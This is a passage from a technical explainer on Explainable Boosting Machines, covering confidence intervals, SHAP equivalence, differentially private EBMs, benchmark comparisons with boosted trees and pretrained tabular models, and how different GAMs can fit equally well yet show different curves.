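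With ten yes-or-no features, an additive model has 11 free parameters, and a table with a separate value for every combination has 1,024. If the noise variance is 1, the estimation error with 10,000 cases is about 0.001 for the additive model and 0.102 for the table. The additive model is more accurate as long as the interactions have a variance below about 0.10. With a million cases, this threshold falls to 0.001. Adding all 45 pairs to the additive model gives it only 56 parameters, so modeling real pairwise interactions adds little estimation error here.

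The additive model's advantage over unrestricted boosting is smaller than its advantage over the full table in this calculation. Unrestricted boosting doesn't estimate every combination separately, and small trees, a low learning rate and early stopping all reduce its variance.

Fang and colleagues show that ordinary gradient boosting quickly overfitted medical data on diabetes and a simulated sine wave as training continued, while the EBM did not. The sine wave has only one feature, so leaving out interactions cannot explain the EBM's result there. The researchers credit its very low learning rate. When they tuned every method over 100 trials on three other datasets, gradient boosting and random forests were more accurate than the EBM.

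Using more interactions does not always improve accuracy. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) measured the average number of features per term in several classifiers on four small datasets. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training cases, relied on very large interactions but tended to be less accurate than an EBM without pairs. On the more complex datasets, at least one other model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the EBM.

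### Confidence intervals for the curves

The spread between an EBM's bags has no proven relationship to the true uncertainty of its curves. Fang and colleagues changed the fitting procedure so that they could prove one. Their main change is to average the trees instead of adding them up, a method that Zhou and Hooker introduced in 2019 as Boulevard regularization. After tree number b, a feature's curve becomes

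new curve = (b − 1)/b × old curve + λ/b × new tree

where λ is the learning rate. Suppose the correct height of a curve in some bin is 1, each tree fits the remaining error exactly, and λ is 1. The first tree gives a height of 1. The second finds no error left and outputs 0, so the average falls to 0.5. The third finds an error of 0.5 and outputs 0.5, which leaves the average unchanged, and so does every later tree. In general the height settles at λ/(1 + λ) of the correct value, and the program multiplies the finished curve by (1 + λ)/λ to correct this. Because the process settles by itself, nobody has to decide when to stop training.

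Fang and colleagues prove that the averaged trees converge to a kernel ridge regression for each feature, which predicts with a weighted sum of the training outcomes. The weights depend on how similar each training case is to the new one, and a penalty shrinks the result. For the age curve, two patients count as similar if the age trees often put them in the same leaf.

A weighted sum is much easier to analyse than a long chain of trees. If its weights don't depend on the noise, its standard error is σ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With enough data, it is also approximately normal, which gives the usual confidence intervals.

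For example, suppose the curve's height at age 70 is the equally weighted average of 100 patients' outcomes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 2/√100 = 0.2, so a 95% confidence interval is ±0.39. An interval for the result of refitting the model on new data is √2 times as wide, or ±0.55, because both fits vary. An interval for one new patient's outcome also includes the noise, which makes it about ±3.9. Fang, Tan and Hooker had already developed these three kinds of interval for ordinary boosting in *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (2025), but only for the whole prediction, not for separate curves.

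The new proof makes several assumptions:

- The true function is a sum of one curve per feature, and no curve is steeper than some fixed limit.
- The noise has the same variance for every case.
- The positions of the splits don't depend on the outcomes that determine the leaf values. A program can ensure this by calculating the leaf values from separate data.
- The leaves become narrower as the data grow, but each still holds many cases.
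- The features don't overlap too much.

The last assumption depends on the version of the algorithm. One version updates all features at the same time. At a normal learning rate, its proof requires functions of different features to be uncorrelated, which rules out concurvity. Fang and colleagues call this assumption strong and offer a second version, which leaves out a feature's own curve when computing the residuals for its next tree. That version allows some overlap between any two features, but only up to 1/(p − 1) for p features, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. With 20 features, this is about 0.05.

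### How quickly the error falls

Under these assumptions, the squared error falls in proportion to p·n^(−2/3). The exponent comes from balancing two sources of error. If the program estimates the curve at age 70 by averaging over a window of ages of width h, any slope in the curve within the window adds a squared error of order h². The window contains about nh cases, so noise adds a squared error of order 1/(nh). The two are equal when h is n^(−1/3), and each is then n^(−2/3). With p curves to estimate, the total is p times as large.

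Using eight times as many cases therefore reduces the error to a quarter. No method can achieve a better rate for all additive functions of this kind. For equally smooth functions of p features without the additive restriction, the best possible rate is n^(−2/(p + 2)). With ten features, reducing the error to a quarter would then take 4,096 times as many cases. But if the true function contains interactions, an additive model's error stops falling when it reaches the unavoidable loss.

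Fang and colleagues tested the second version on simulated additive data with 1,000 cases. They compared it with an EBM refitted on 250 bootstrap samples and with BRATD, a similar method for unrestricted boosting. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the target.

| Features | Method | Error (RMSE) | Coverage | Average width | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Bootstrapped EBM | 0.514 | 29% | 0.39 | 26 |
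| 5 | Modified EBM | 0.661 | 95% | 2.61 | 3 |
| 5 | BRATD | 0.611 | 96% | 2.90 | 10 |
| 20 | Bootstrapped EBM | 0.583 | 51% | 0.80 | 43 |
| 20 | Modified EBM | 1.004 | 95% | 3.90 | 12 |
| 20 | BRATD | 1.332 | 95% | 5.12 | 11 |

With five features, the unrestricted method was slightly more accurate than the modified EBM, but with 20 it was clearly less accurate, as the theory would suggest. The standard EBM had the lowest error in both cases, so the better intervals came with a considerable loss of accuracy.

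The comparison may be unfair to the bootstrap. The standard EBM's error hardly grows when the number of curves quadruples, which suggests that most of the error is noise in the outcomes. If so, the researchers checked the intervals against new outcomes rather than the true function. Bootstrap intervals measure only how much the fitted model varies, so they would miss most new outcomes even if they described the curves correctly. In a more direct test, which used a formula with four features, Fang and colleagues report good coverage for all four curves.

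On four real datasets with about 100 features each, coverage was again close to 95%. The modified EBM had nearly the same error as the standard one on three of them. On the fourth, 50,000 matches of a computer game, the reported errors were 0.142 for the modified version and 0.013 for the standard EBM. Training took 29 seconds instead of more than an hour.

Unlike the EBM that people use, the modified algorithm has no pairwise terms or outer bags and can't handle yes-or-no outcomes, so it couldn't provide intervals for a typical hospital risk model. Fang and colleagues expect that they can extend it to pairwise terms and yes-or-no outcomes, but they don't discuss bagging. On an obesity dataset, the modified algorithm's curves mostly resembled those of a standard EBM, but the two models estimated different effects of gender on weight.

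Much less is proven about the standard algorithm. According to Krúpová and colleagues, a 2023 theorem by Delong and others implies that cyclic boosting converges on the training data if the loss is convex and there is no bagging. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the limit is unique or that the model predicts new cases well. Krúpová and colleagues know of no theoretical guarantees for boosting with bagged trees.

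### When SHAP values equal the curves

To calculate SHAP values, a program needs the model's output when it knows only some of a patient's features. In the interventional version, it fixes the known features at the patient's values, takes the others from randomly chosen training cases, and averages the scores. For an additive model and a set S of known features, this gives

v(S) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) for the features in S + Σ E[fⱼ] for the others

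The curves are centred, so the last sum is zero. Revealing the patient's age therefore adds f(age), the height of the age curve, whichever features are already known. Averaging over every order doesn't change this number, so the interventional Shapley value of a feature equals the height of its centred curve. The features don't need to be independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

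Observational SHAP draws the unknown features only from cases that match the known ones, so its values are guaranteed to match the model's curves only if the features are independent. Suppose two columns are identical and the model uses only the first, so the second has a flat curve at zero. Knowing either column determines the score, so observational SHAP gives each column half the credit. Interventional SHAP gives all the credit to the first.

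Bordt and von Luxburg prove both results. They also fitted an EBM without pairwise interactions to census data and ran a standard SHAP program on it. The SHAP values lay almost exactly on the EBM's curve. The result applies to the score, not the probability.

With interactions, the Shapley value of feature i becomes

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ × (its pair terms) + ⅓ × (its three-way terms) + …

In the example with A and B at equal weights, the curve for A is 1 when A is 1. If B is also 1, the heatmap adds 1 and A's Shapley value is 1.5. If B is 0, the heatmap subtracts 1 and A's Shapley value is 0.5. On a plot of SHAP values against A, the points would scatter above and below the curve. A feature's SHAP value can be zero if its interactions cancel out.

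Second-order Shapley values avoid this by giving one number to each feature and another to each pair. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that these values recover a set of curves and heatmaps that adds up exactly to the model. When features are correlated, the set may differ from the one the EBM displays, although both describe the model correctly. For example, if A and B agree in 80% of cases, the second-order values for A are −1.6 and 0.4, while the purified curve for A takes the values −1 and 1.

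The same mathematics can split any black-box model into single-feature curves, pairwise terms and larger interactions. The researchers' implementation evaluates every subset of the features, which means more than a million subsets for 20 features, and has to estimate each average from samples. In their tests, up to a million samples were enough to measure a three-way interaction precisely, but only enough to detect a seven-way one.

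### Differential privacy

A curve fitted to medical records can reveal something about the patients, especially in bins with few cases. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change what an algorithm publishes. For any two datasets that differ in one person, and any set of possible results,

P(result from dataset 1) ≤ e^ε × P(result from dataset 2) + δ

Smaller values of the privacy budget ε give stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, one person's data can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. At ε = 4, the limit is 55 times.

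Nori and colleagues built a private EBM by changing three parts of cyclic boosting:

1. For each feature, the user supplies a minimum and a maximum. The program divides this range into equal bins, adds noise to the number of people in each, and merges small bins.
2. At each boosting step, the program chooses the split points at random instead of searching for the best ones.
3. In each leaf, it adds noise to the sum of the residuals and divides by the noisy number of people.

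The first step uses 10% of the privacy budget, and the noise in the leaves uses the rest. The fixed rotation and random splits use none of it because they don't depend on anyone's data. The current default for ordinary EBMs, which picks the feature with the largest gain, would use some of the budget at every step. Choosing pairs with FAST would also use some of the budget. The private version fits only curves.

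The amount of noise needed depends on how much one person can change a leaf's sum of residuals. A residual is the person's outcome minus the current prediction, and the prediction comes from curves that the proof treats as public. Each person is in only one leaf, so they can change its sum by at most R, the range of possible outcomes. Noise with a standard deviation of σR hides this change, with a privacy loss of 1/σ per step. Over E rounds and K features, the total privacy loss is √(EK)/σ.

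One of the datasets contained hospital patients with 46 features. Training for 300 rounds takes 13,800 steps, but privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the total is only about 117 times the loss from a single step. Reaching about ε = 1 then requires noise with a σ of roughly 500. In a leaf with 4,000 patients and outcomes of 0 or 1, this noise changes the average residual by about 0.125, which a learning rate of 0.01 reduces to about 0.001. A tree with 31 leaves would have only about 390 of 12,000 patients in each leaf, and the noise in the average would be ten times as large. Using few leaves therefore helps preserve accuracy as well as privacy.

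Nori and colleagues compared the private EBM with DPBoost, a private version of unrestricted boosting, and with private logistic regression. The table gives the AUC at δ = 10⁻⁶, averaged over 25 random splits of the data.

| Dataset | Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 4 | No privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | EBM | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.923 |
| | DPBoost | 0.558 | 0.734 | 0.928 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.488 | 0.549 | 0.603 |
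| Credit card fraud | EBM | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.965 |
| | DPBoost | 0.442 | 0.465 | 0.726 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.558 | 0.539 | 0.922 |
| Hospital patients | EBM | 0.793 | 0.835 | 0.847 |
| | DPBoost | 0.515 | 0.567 | 0.836 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.463 | 0.542 | 0.744 |
| Customers leaving | EBM | 0.829 | 0.839 | 0.848 |
| | DPBoost | 0.484 | 0.716 | 0.836 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.541 | 0.615 | 0.844 |

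The private EBM was more accurate than the two other methods on all eight datasets and at all five privacy budgets. However, the researchers used default settings throughout, because tuning would use up some of the privacy budget. Even without noise, some of the other methods did badly, for example logistic regression on the income data and unrestricted boosting on the fraud data. The EBM's advantage is therefore partly due to poor settings for the other methods.

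The formula used to calculate total privacy loss also affects accuracy. An older, looser formula requires more noise for the same guarantee, and with it the EBM's AUC on the hospital data at ε = 0.5 was 0.714 instead of 0.793.

Privacy reduced accuracy much more on some of the datasets with numerical outcomes. For Californian house prices, the EBM's error was $51,644 without privacy, $73,754 at ε = 4 and $79,967 at ε = 0.5. Ordinary linear regression without privacy had an error of $69,850, lower than the private EBM's at any privacy budget. Doubling the budget from ε = 4 to ε = 8 reduced the EBM's error by less than 1%, so the noise is probably not the main cause. The random splits and coarser bins may matter more.

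The noise can also distort individual curves. At ε = 1, the hospital model gave patients aged 80 a considerably lower risk than those aged 77 or 82. Someone who sees this can correct the curve by hand or use isotonic regression to keep it from falling with age. Neither correction weakens the privacy guarantee, because both use only the published curves and bin counts, not the patients' data.

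## Benchmark comparisons with black-box models

How much an EBM's restrictions reduce its accuracy depends on how strong the omitted interactions are in real data and how well a black-box model can learn them from a limited sample. Several groups have measured this by fitting both kinds of model to the same datasets. Some found no loss of accuracy and others found a clear loss, largely because they used different kinds of data and different measures of accuracy.

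### Early claims of parity

The InterpretML project has long published a small table on GitHub that compares the EBM with three other models by AUC:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Breast cancer | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Customers leaving | 0.849 | 0.824 | 0.828 | 0.852 |
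| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The EBM has the best or joint-best score on all five datasets, but logistic regression comes within 0.003 of it on four of them. If a linear model does almost as well as anything else, interactions probably matter little, so those four datasets can't show how much accuracy a model loses by leaving them out. XGBoost's low score on heart disease looks like overfitting, since that dataset has only about 300 patients.

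Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, ran a much larger comparison of seven kinds of GAM, including the EBM, and seven widely used machine-learning models on 20 datasets. The comparison took 68,500 model runs, including a search over each model's settings. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

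That conclusion rules out only the idea that high accuracy requires a black-box model, and a few datasets on which a GAM does as well are enough to support it. A GAM could still be less accurate on most datasets, or much less accurate on some. Someone choosing a model needs to know how often a GAM is less accurate and by how much.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) used far more datasets. They compared nine interpretable methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven on 79 datasets with two classes, including the EBM in both comparisons. The methods ranked in a stable order for numerical outcomes, with the EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, at the top. For two-class outcomes, the order changed from dataset to dataset.

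However, they did not include any black-box models. Their results support choosing an EBM over a decision tree or a linear model when the outcome is a number, but can't show how well it predicts compared with LightGBM. They also deleted rows and columns with missing values, because most of the methods can't handle them. The EBM can, so this removed one of its practical advantages.

### Forty datasets with two classes

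*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) introduces IAIML, a classifier built from a limited number of simple patterns. The paper compares two versions of IAIML with the EBM, RuleFit and two black-box models, LightGBM and XGBoost. RuleFit combines rules from an ensemble of trees in a linear model. Of the 40 datasets, 24 are real, on subjects such as credit risk, marketing and health, and 16 are synthetic. Krishnamoorthy tuned every model using only the training data.

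When Krishnamoorthy ranked the six models on each dataset, the EBM had the best average rank, 2.75, followed by LightGBM with 2.80 and XGBoost with 3.20. The real and synthetic datasets gave different results, though:

| Model | AUC, 24 real datasets | AUC, 16 synthetic datasets | Parts to inspect, real datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 0.9295 | 3,051 leaves |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 0.9350 | 2,278 table cells |
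| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 0.9301 | 1,674 leaves |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 0.9289 | 133 rules and linear terms |
| IAIML, better version | 0.9002 | 0.9259 | 140 patterns and features |

Krishnamoorthy designed the synthetic datasets to test how models handle interactions, and many depend on pairs of features, which suits the EBM. On one dataset with two interacting pairs among 100 features, the EBM's AUC was 0.956, compared with 0.881 for XGBoost and 0.870 for LightGBM. Trees built one split at a time have trouble with such pairs. Another dataset depends on groups of three features, and all six models did little better than guessing on it.

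On the real datasets, LightGBM led the EBM by 0.0014 and classified 87.9% of cases correctly, compared with 87.4% for the EBM. Krishnamoorthy tested statistical significance only for comparisons with IAIML, so the small gap between LightGBM and the EBM may be due to chance.

Replacing LightGBM with the EBM lowered the AUC by 0.0014, and replacing the EBM with RuleFit, which has 133 parts to inspect instead of thousands, lowered it by another 0.0077.

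### TabArena

The most thorough comparison comes from TabArena, a public leaderboard for models of tabular data. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) checked 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. They removed duplicates, artificial data, images converted into tables and datasets not collected for prediction. They also removed tasks for which a random split into training and test data would be misleading, such as predicting later events from earlier ones. Of the 51 datasets, 30 have two classes, eight have more than two and 13 have numerical outcomes.

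For most models, the researchers tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. The EBM's developers supplied the ranges for its settings. Each model appears on the leaderboard in three versions: with default settings, with the best settings found, and as a weighted ensemble of several settings. The researchers tested every version on nine or 30 splits of each dataset.

The board ranks models by Elo rating, a system from chess. Two models play a match on each dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. A lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

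1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1000. The last column below comes from Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a copy of the board from 10 June 2026.

| Model | Default, 2025 | Tuned, 2025 | Tuned and ensembled, 2025 | Best version, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN-3 (pretrained) | – | – | – | 1673 |
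| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 | 1433 |
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 | 1417 |
| XGBoost | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 | 1375 |
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 | 1272 |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 | 1171 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 856 | 882 | 919 | 962 |

In June 2026, LightGBM was 161 points ahead of the EBM, which means it should have the lower error on about 72% of datasets. In 2025 the gap was 240 points, or about 80%. The gap may have narrowed even if the EBM didn't improve, because ratings depend on which other models are on the board, and the older ratings moved closer together as new models joined. LightGBM lost 99 points and linear regression gained 43.

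The EBM still scores much closer to the boosted ensembles than to linear regression. In June 2026 it led linear regression by 310 points, which corresponds to winning on about 86% of datasets.

### How large the gaps are

An Elo rating is based on wins and losses, not their margins, so a model's loss by 0.001 on one dataset counts the same as its loss by a third on another.

Erickson and colleagues therefore also report improvability, the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given model's, averaged over the datasets. For example, if a model's error is 10 and the best method's is 8, the improvability is 20%. In 2025, it was 14.4% for the tuned and ensembled EBM and 8.3% for LightGBM. These figures imply that LightGBM's errors were typically about 7% lower than the EBM's.

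A model can beat another more often and still be further from the best method on average. *New LBs*, LennartPurucker's update to the leaderboard's files, gives separate ratings for the 38 classification datasets. With default settings, the EBM was rated 1265 and LightGBM 1198, so the EBM should win about 60% of the time. But the EBM's improvability, which measures its average gap to the best method, was worse, at 16.6% compared with 15.4% for LightGBM.

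Erickson and colleagues also published every model's score on every dataset, which makes it possible to compare the EBM and LightGBM one dataset at a time. These are the results for the tuned and ensembled versions, using the rounded scores in the paper:

| Outcome | Datasets | EBM better | Tied | LightGBM better | Median difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two classes | 30 | 6 | 4 | 20 | EBM's AUC 0.002 lower |
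| More than two classes | 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 | EBM's log loss 7% higher |
| Numerical | 13 | 1 | 0 | 12 | EBM's error 10% higher |

Log loss is the average negative log-likelihood, so it penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. The error for numerical outcomes is the root mean squared error.

This table explains much of the disagreement between the studies. InterpretML's table and Krishnamoorthy's study include only datasets with two classes and measure accuracy mainly by AUC. The accuracy gap is also small on TabArena's 30 two-class datasets, where the EBM's AUC was more than 0.01 below LightGBM's on just three. The gap is usually much larger when the outcome is a number.

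Improvability can also make a small gap look large, because Erickson and colleagues define the error for two-class problems as 1 − AUC. On a survey of airline passengers, the EBM had an AUC of 0.986 and LightGBM 0.995. The difference is only 0.009, but the EBM's error is almost three times as large. That could matter if staff have to investigate every false alarm, but not if they only need a rough ranking.

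### What makes the gap wider

The datasets differ far more from one another than the averages suggest. These are some of the largest and smallest gaps, again for the tuned and ensembled versions:

| Dataset | Rows | Measure | Linear or logistic | EBM | LightGBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise from aircraft wings | 1,503 | Error | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.451 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | Error | 5.142 | 4.226 | 3.384 |
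| Diamond prices | 53,940 | Error | 1,144 | 612 | 519 |
| Strength of concrete | 1,030 | Error | 8.150 | 4.371 | 4.212 |
| Healthcare expenses | 1,338 | Error | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,512 |
| Use of coupons by drivers | 12,684 | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 |
| Access rights of employees | 32,769 | AUC | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.858 |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| Diabetes | 768 | AUC | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
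| Polish company bankruptcies | 5,910 | AUC | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.957 |

Noise in the outcome explains part of the pattern. Suppose a model misses interactions with a variance of 0.05. This raises its root mean squared error by only about 2.5% if the noise has a variance of 1, but by 41% if the noise has a variance of 0.05. The sound from aircraft wings is a physical measurement that the features predict very well, so missed interactions make up a large share of the remaining error. Credit card default depends on many things that the bank doesn't record. Even the best model on TabArena reached an AUC of only 0.788 on that task, so no model has much room to do better than the EBM.

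The gap between additive and black-box models can be large even when the outcome is yes or no, as it was for printed letters in the experiments by Lou and colleagues. TabArena's curators excluded letter and digit recognition because better methods now exist for images. That is sensible for a tabular benchmark, but it removes a type of task on which additive models do especially badly.

The amount of data matters too, because an unrestricted model needs many cases to estimate interactions reliably. Five of the numerical datasets have fewer than 2,000 rows, and on four of those the EBM's error was at most 4% higher than LightGBM's. On seven of the eight larger datasets, it was at least 8% higher. The exception among the small datasets is aircraft wings, where the gap was large. The exception among the larger ones is food delivery times, where the gap was only 0.5% despite 45,451 rows, so a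 large dataset doesn't always have interactions worth modelling.

Features with many categories may also be difficult for EBMs. All the features in the dataset on employees' access rights are categorical, and the EBM did worse there than logistic regression. CatBoost, which has special methods for categories, reached 0.883.

Billa and colleagues tried to use a dataset's properties, such as its size and how close to linear it is, to predict which interpretable method would do best. This worked for numerical outcomes but not for classes. So for a yes-or-no outcome, fitting both an EBM and a black-box model to the data in question is the only reliable way to find out how much worse the EBM predicts.

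### Tuning and the number of pairs

With default settings, the EBM's Elo rating in 2025 (1202) was almost the same as LightGBM's (1206). Tuning and ensembling added 326 points to LightGBM's rating but only 90 to the EBM's. A study that uses default settings can therefore miss a clear gap that appears with careful tuning.

The choice of comparison model matters just as much. Default CatBoost had a rating of 1432, so it should beat even the tuned and ensembled EBM on about 69% of datasets. A researcher who compared default models and chose CatBoost instead of LightGBM would conclude that the EBM performs substantially worse.

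The EBM's settings may have hurt its performance, especially for numerical outcomes. In the 2025 tuning, the number of pairs was between 0.95 and 0.999 times the number of features, or about one pair per feature. InterpretML's current default for numerical outcomes is five pairs per feature. The aircraft-wing dataset has five features and ten possible pairs, so the tuned EBMs used only about half of the pairs. With the current default, the EBM would use every possible pair on nine of the 13 numerical datasets, which should reduce the gap.

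On one dataset, where the task is to classify websites as phishing, suspicious or legitimate from nine categorical features, the EBM seems to have used no feature pairs. Its log loss was 0.357, almost the same as logistic regression's 0.358, while LightGBM's was 0.247. With only categorical features, logistic regression can give each category its own contribution, so it can represent the same functions as an EBM without pairs and should score about the same.

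The EBM's training time rose from 1,332 seconds per 1,000 rows in the paper to 2,930 in the June 2026 copy of the board, while the times for LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost stayed the same. This suggests that the maintainers ran the EBM again, possibly with different settings, such as more feature pairs.

TabArena also tests models on the features as supplied, and Erickson and colleagues note that better features could change the ranking. Better features could help an EBM in particular. If an outcome depends on the product of length and width, an analyst can add area as a feature, and the EBM can then show its effect as a single curve. An unrestricted ensemble gains less from the added feature because it can already approximate the product.

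### Whether an ensemble of EBMs is still additive

The highest-rated version of the EBM on TabArena is an ensemble of several EBMs. Even the default and tuned versions average eight models, each trained on a different part of the data. Whether such an average is still a glass-box model depends on what is being averaged.

For numerical outcomes without a transforming link, averaging the EBMs' tables gives the same predictions as averaging the EBMs' predictions. If the EBMs include different feature pairs, the combined model has more heatmaps than any one of them.

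For classes, averaging the log-odds would also keep the model additive, and this is what InterpretML does with its own bags. But AutoGluon, the library that runs the models for TabArena, normally averages probabilities. Suppose one EBM has a score of 4A − 4 and another has a score of 4B − 4, where A and B are each 0 or 1:

| A | B | Probability, model 1 | Probability, model 2 | Average probability | Log-odds of the average | Average of the log-odds |
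| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | −4.00 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.259 | −1.05 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.259 | −1.05 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0 |

When the ensemble averages the two models' probabilities, changing A from 0 to 1 adds 2.95 to the log-odds if B is 0 but only 1.05 if B is 1. The ensemble therefore has an interaction that neither model contains, and no single curve for A can describe A's effect exactly. When the ensemble averages log-odds instead, the same change adds 2 whether B is 0 or 1.

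This matters little if the models are similar, because the two kinds of average are then almost the same. The eight models within one version should be similar, since they use the same settings and mostly the same training rows. Models in an ensemble that combines different settings are less certain to be similar.

For a team that needs one readable model, the relevant rating is therefore the tuned version's 1236 rather than 1292. A team that doesn't need to read the model can use LightGBM's ensemble, which is rated 1532. Its 296-point lead over the tuned version corresponds to a win rate of about 85%.

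### Training and prediction time

TabArena also records how long each model takes. The table gives the median seconds per 1,000 rows in 2025, on computers with eight processor cores. Training time for the tuned models includes all the settings the researchers tried.

| Model | Training, default | Training, tuned | Prediction, default | Prediction, tuned | Prediction, ensembled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
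| EBM | 4.7 | 1,332 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| LightGBM | 2.0 | 417 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 2.64 |
| XGBoost | 1.9 | 693 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 1.69 |
| CatBoost | 6.8 | 1,658 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.65 |

The EBM takes two to three times as long to train as LightGBM but predicts faster (about 16 times faster for the tuned versions). A black-box ensemble sends each case through every tree, whereas an EBM only looks up values in its tables.

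Krishnamoorthy measured a similar difference in training time. Fitting one EBM took an average of 2.3 seconds, compared with 0.4 for LightGBM and 0.5 for XGBoost. Tuning took 21 seconds for the EBM and about eight for each of the others. The extra time rarely matters on datasets of this size, but it matters more when a team must refit the model many times, for example to estimate uncertainty by resampling.

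The EBM also had a small advantage on TabArena because the one-hour training limit worked for other models but not for the EBM. Fewer than 1% of the settings reached the limit, so this probably had little effect on the EBM's rating.

### Pretrained models

Boosted trees are no longer the most accurate models on tables of this size. The top four single models on the June 2026 board are all pretrained models, also called tabular foundation models. These are trained on a very large number of other datasets before the user supplies any data. An early version of TabPFN was trained on about 100 million synthetic datasets, according to Codesota. The user then supplies the training rows along with the new cases, and the model predicts the outcomes directly, without growing trees or fitting curves.

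TabPFN-3 had a rating of 1673 with default settings, 240 points above LightGBM and 401 above the EBM. Those leads correspond to expected win rates of 80% and 91%. On the 36 smaller datasets, it led LightGBM by 253 points. It trains in about five seconds per 1,000 rows, but it needs a graphics processor, and its predictions take 0.58 seconds per 1,000 rows.

In October 2026, Kalelioğlu found the same order in *Tabular Models Benchmark*, which tested 13 models on 19 datasets but did not include the EBM. On a separate Elo scale, LightGBM scored 673, TabPFN-3 961 and the winner, LimiX-2, 1503. The size of these gaps is doubtful because XGBoost scored 527, below logistic regression at 554, which would be very unusual for a well-tuned XGBoost model.

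Both comparisons split the data at random, so they don't show how the models would do on later data or on new groups of people. The TabArena team has since released a follow-up benchmark, BeyondArena, with a paper on the generality of pretrained models.

As with LightGBM, the pretrained models' advantage over an EBM depends on the data. In the 2025 results, the best pretrained model had an error of 2.912 on protein structure, compared with 4.226 for the tuned and ensembled EBM. On aircraft wings, the errors were 1.074 and 1.935. But the AUCs were close on diabetes (0.844 and 0.840) and credit card default (0.788 and 0.784).

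## Tests of whether the curves show the true relationships

A curve can misrepresent the model, misrepresent how the outcome varies with the feature in the data, or show a real association that readers mistake for a causal effect. A glass-box model rules out only the first problem, because its curves consist of the numbers that go into the prediction. To find out how often fitted curves misrepresent the data, researchers have compared algorithms on the same datasets, simulated outcomes from known curves, and refitted models to new samples.

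### Equally accurate models with different curves

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, fitted nine kinds of GAM to ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, most of them medical. The main ones were an EBM without pairs, bagged XGBoost stumps, splines, logistic regression and FLAM, which penalises every jump in a curve, so its curves have flat stretches and few steps. They also built EBM-BF, an EBM that always boosts whichever feature reduces the error most.

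One dataset covers reoffending among 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. EBM-BF, FLAM and splines had almost the same AUC on it, between 0.742 and 0.745, but their curves disagreed. EBM-BF showed almost no effect of race, whereas splines showed a strong one. For length of stay, the FLAM curve was flat and the spline curve rose steeply.

Many models can predict about equally well with different internal structures, which Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001. According to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), some accurate GAMs use a few features with complicated curves, and others use more features with simpler ones. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) warns that models with the same test error can have different curves when features are correlated. Test accuracy therefore isn't enough to decide which curve for race to believe.

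### How a flat curve can hide an effect

Suppose race is correlated with other features, such as postcode. A model that concentrates on its strongest features can fit much of the difference between racial groups through the postcode curve and leave the race curve flat. Its predictions still differ by race, but a reader who checks only the race curve won't see the difference.

Chang and colleagues measure this tendency with a score they call feature density. They start with the intercept alone and add back the fitted curves one at a time, each time choosing the one that reduces the error most. They plot the remaining error after each step, on a scale from 100 at the start to 0 with all the curves, and take the average height of the plot. The score is close to 0 if one feature accounts for nearly all the reduction in error, and close to 50 if many features contribute equally. The EBM averaged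 20.4, and EBM-BF averaged 16.2, the lowest of the eight models they scored.

Relying on fewer features also affected some minorities more than others. On census income data, EBM-BF's log loss was 5.3% higher than the EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other" and 7% higher for the 311 American Indians and Eskimos. For the larger Black and Asian groups, the increase was about the same as for white people. On the Florida data, the loss was 6.5% higher for Asian defendants and 2.3% lower for Native Americans, but those groups had only 31 and 11 people, too few for either figure to be reliable.

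Removing a sensitive feature can have a similar effect. When Chang and colleagues removed race from the EBM that predicts income, the model's overall loss rose by 0.15%, but its loss for American Indians and Eskimos rose by 5.6%.

They recommend the EBM for finding bias because the version they tested visits every feature in turn. The current default instead boosts the feature with the largest gain, which makes it more like EBM-BF, so it may not show weak effects as reliably.

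### Recovering curves that are known in advance

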